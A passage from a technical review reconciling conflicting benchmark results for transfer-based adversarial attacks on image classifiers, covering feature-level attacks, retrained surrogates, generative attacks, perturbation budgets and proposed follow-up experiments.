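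Zhao and colleagues used the second stage of ResNet-50, conv3_x, for both attacks, while the review relies on the library's code to specify the layer. Newer ResNet-50 weights could also make a different layer the best choice, as changing the optimizer did in TA-Bench. A poor choice of layer is therefore a plausible explanation, especially for NAA. The step count and probably the surrogate also differ, but nobody has shown how much either contributes.

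TA-Bench and TransferAttackEval also give conflicting results on whether FIA or NAA is the better attack at a budget of 16/255. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FIA beats NAA in TransferAttackEval. In TA-Bench, NAA beats FIA by 14 points from the same surrogate (30.41% victim accuracy against 44.43%, where lower means a stronger attack) and leads from all ten surrogates. At the smaller budget of 8/255, however, FIA also leads from ResNet-50 in TA-Bench.

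### DRA at two budgets

DRA averages 86.4% in the 2026 review, the highest of any surrogate modification, but in TA-Bench its retrained ResNet-50 made the combined optimizer 15 points weaker. The review used MI-FGSM at 16/255, while that TA-Bench result came from a much stronger attack at 8/255.

Li and colleagues also ran both of their optimizers at 16/255, which lets us separate the two differences. The table gives victim accuracy for attacks crafted on ResNet-50, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

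| Budget | I-FGSM, ordinary network | I-FGSM, DRA | Combined optimizer, ordinary network | Combined optimizer, DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87.79% | 48.55% | 35.70% | 51.10% |
| 16/255 | 76.99% | 13.43% | 15.30% | 14.66% |

At the larger budget, DRA no longer hurts the combined optimizer. With plain I-FGSM, it reaches a success rate of 86.6%, close to its 88.2% on undefended victims in the review, although the victims are different. The two studies therefore largely agree about DRA as a standalone attack at 16/255.

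The budget explains why DRA stops doing damage, but most of the difference in its apparent value comes from the optimizer. At 16/255, DRA lowers victim accuracy by almost 64 points with I-FGSM and by less than one point with the combined optimizer. DRA's high rank in the review is therefore good evidence for using it with a simple attack, but not for adding it to a strong one.

The effect of RFA, the surrogate with adversarial training, changes in the same direction as the budget grows. RFA makes the combined optimizer seven points weaker at 8/255 and almost six points stronger at 16/255. With that optimizer, it also beats DRA at both budgets. Li and colleagues kept the images, victims and retrained networks the same, so the budget's effect is well supported. It remains unclear why these networks need the larger budget.

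The earlier advice against adding the released DRA network at 8/255 applies to ordinary victim models but not to adversarially trained ones. In a separate test on three adversarially trained models, also at 8/255, DRA improved the combined optimizer, lowering mean accuracy from 94.17% to 88.32%. RFA lowered it further, to 86.37%.

### Generators against one augmentation or several

In TransferAttackEval, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, four of the five generative attacks beat DI, the best single augmentation, but in TA-Bench, with a budget of 8/255, the combined optimizer easily beats every generative attack.

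The table reports all results as success rates. Each column averages over a different set of victims, so results are best compared within a column. BIA includes its optional normalization module in both studies.

| Attack | Zhao and colleagues, 16/255 | Zhao and colleagues, 8/255 | Li and colleagues, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 94.6% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| GAPF | 92.7% | 65.6% | 47.1% |
| TTP | 86.9% | 49.3% | 22.1% |
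| BIA | 83.4% | 53.7% | 28.4% |
| GAP | 67.4% | 34.2% | not tested |
| DI | 76.2% | 62.8% | not tested separately |
| Combined optimizer | not tested | not tested | 68.9% |

Halving the budget to 8/255 reverses most of the earlier ranking. DI now beats four of the five generators and trails only GAPF, by less than three points. GAP falls slightly below plain PGD. The comparison between DI and the generators therefore depends on the budget, although Zhao and colleagues describe their results at the two budgets as consistent.

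The studies agree closely on how strong the generators are against the same victim model. At 8/255, the success rates of CDA, GAPF, TTP and BIA on VGG-19 each differ by at most four points between studies. The averages in TA-Bench are lower largely because it includes newer victim models.

Stacking augmentations also matters. GAPF leaves a mean accuracy of 58.0% on the nine TA-Bench victims other than ResNet-50. Li and colleagues, attacking the same victims from ResNet-50, measured 86.2% with SI alone and 82.4% with MI alone, so GAPF still beats these single additions at the smaller budget. The full combination leaves only 35.7%. GAPF uses a ResNet-152, but the larger network probably doesn't account for much of its lead over SI and MI, because the combined optimizer does only 1.4 points better on these victims from ResNet-152 than from ResNet-50.

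The budget and the stronger opponent are therefore both well-supported explanations. It is less certain whether the combined optimizer would still beat the generators at 16/255, though the review by Wang and colleagues suggests that some iterative attack would. On undefended victims at that budget, the generator GAPF averages 87.5%, compared with 50.9% for the iterative attack DI and 96.5% for another iterative attack, OPS.

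### Experiments that would settle the conflicts

A useful experiment would compare DI, scaling alone, mixing alone and the full Admix method on the same ResNet-50, with 15 gradients per step for each. The scaling factors would be random so that the scaled copies stayed different. If full Admix beat scaling alone, mixing would have some benefit that extra computation doesn't explain. If DI still lost to full Admix, the result in the 2026 review would stand.

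TI needs a direct comparison between shifting the image and blurring the gradient. Shifts of up to two pixels in each direction give only 25 positions, so one version of the attack could compute the exact average gradient over all of them at every step. A second version could blur a single gradient with a matching 5 × 5 kernel. A third could use one random shift per step, which would take as little computation as the blur and so separate the effect of the implementation from that of the extra gradients.

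A test should run FIA and NAA on both sets of torchvision's ResNet-50 weights, for 10 and 50 steps, at each of the network's four stages. That makes 16 runs per attack, with MI-FGSM as the baseline on each set of weights. The results would show whether the weights, the number of steps, the layer or a combination of two removed the earlier lead.

It is still unclear which part of the combined optimizer makes DRA unnecessary. An experiment could start with MI-FGSM on the ordinary and retrained networks, then add noise, patch dropping, resizing and shifting, separately and together, at both 8/255 and 16/255. If adding a single augmentation eliminated DRA's gain, that augmentation probably provides the same benefit as DRA.

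The generative attacks need to be tested with a common source network and a range of perturbation budgets. GAPF and CDA could train against the same ResNet-152 that DI and the combined optimizer use as their source. Testing all four on the same victims at 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 would show at which budget the generators start to outperform DI and whether they ever outperform the combined optimizer.
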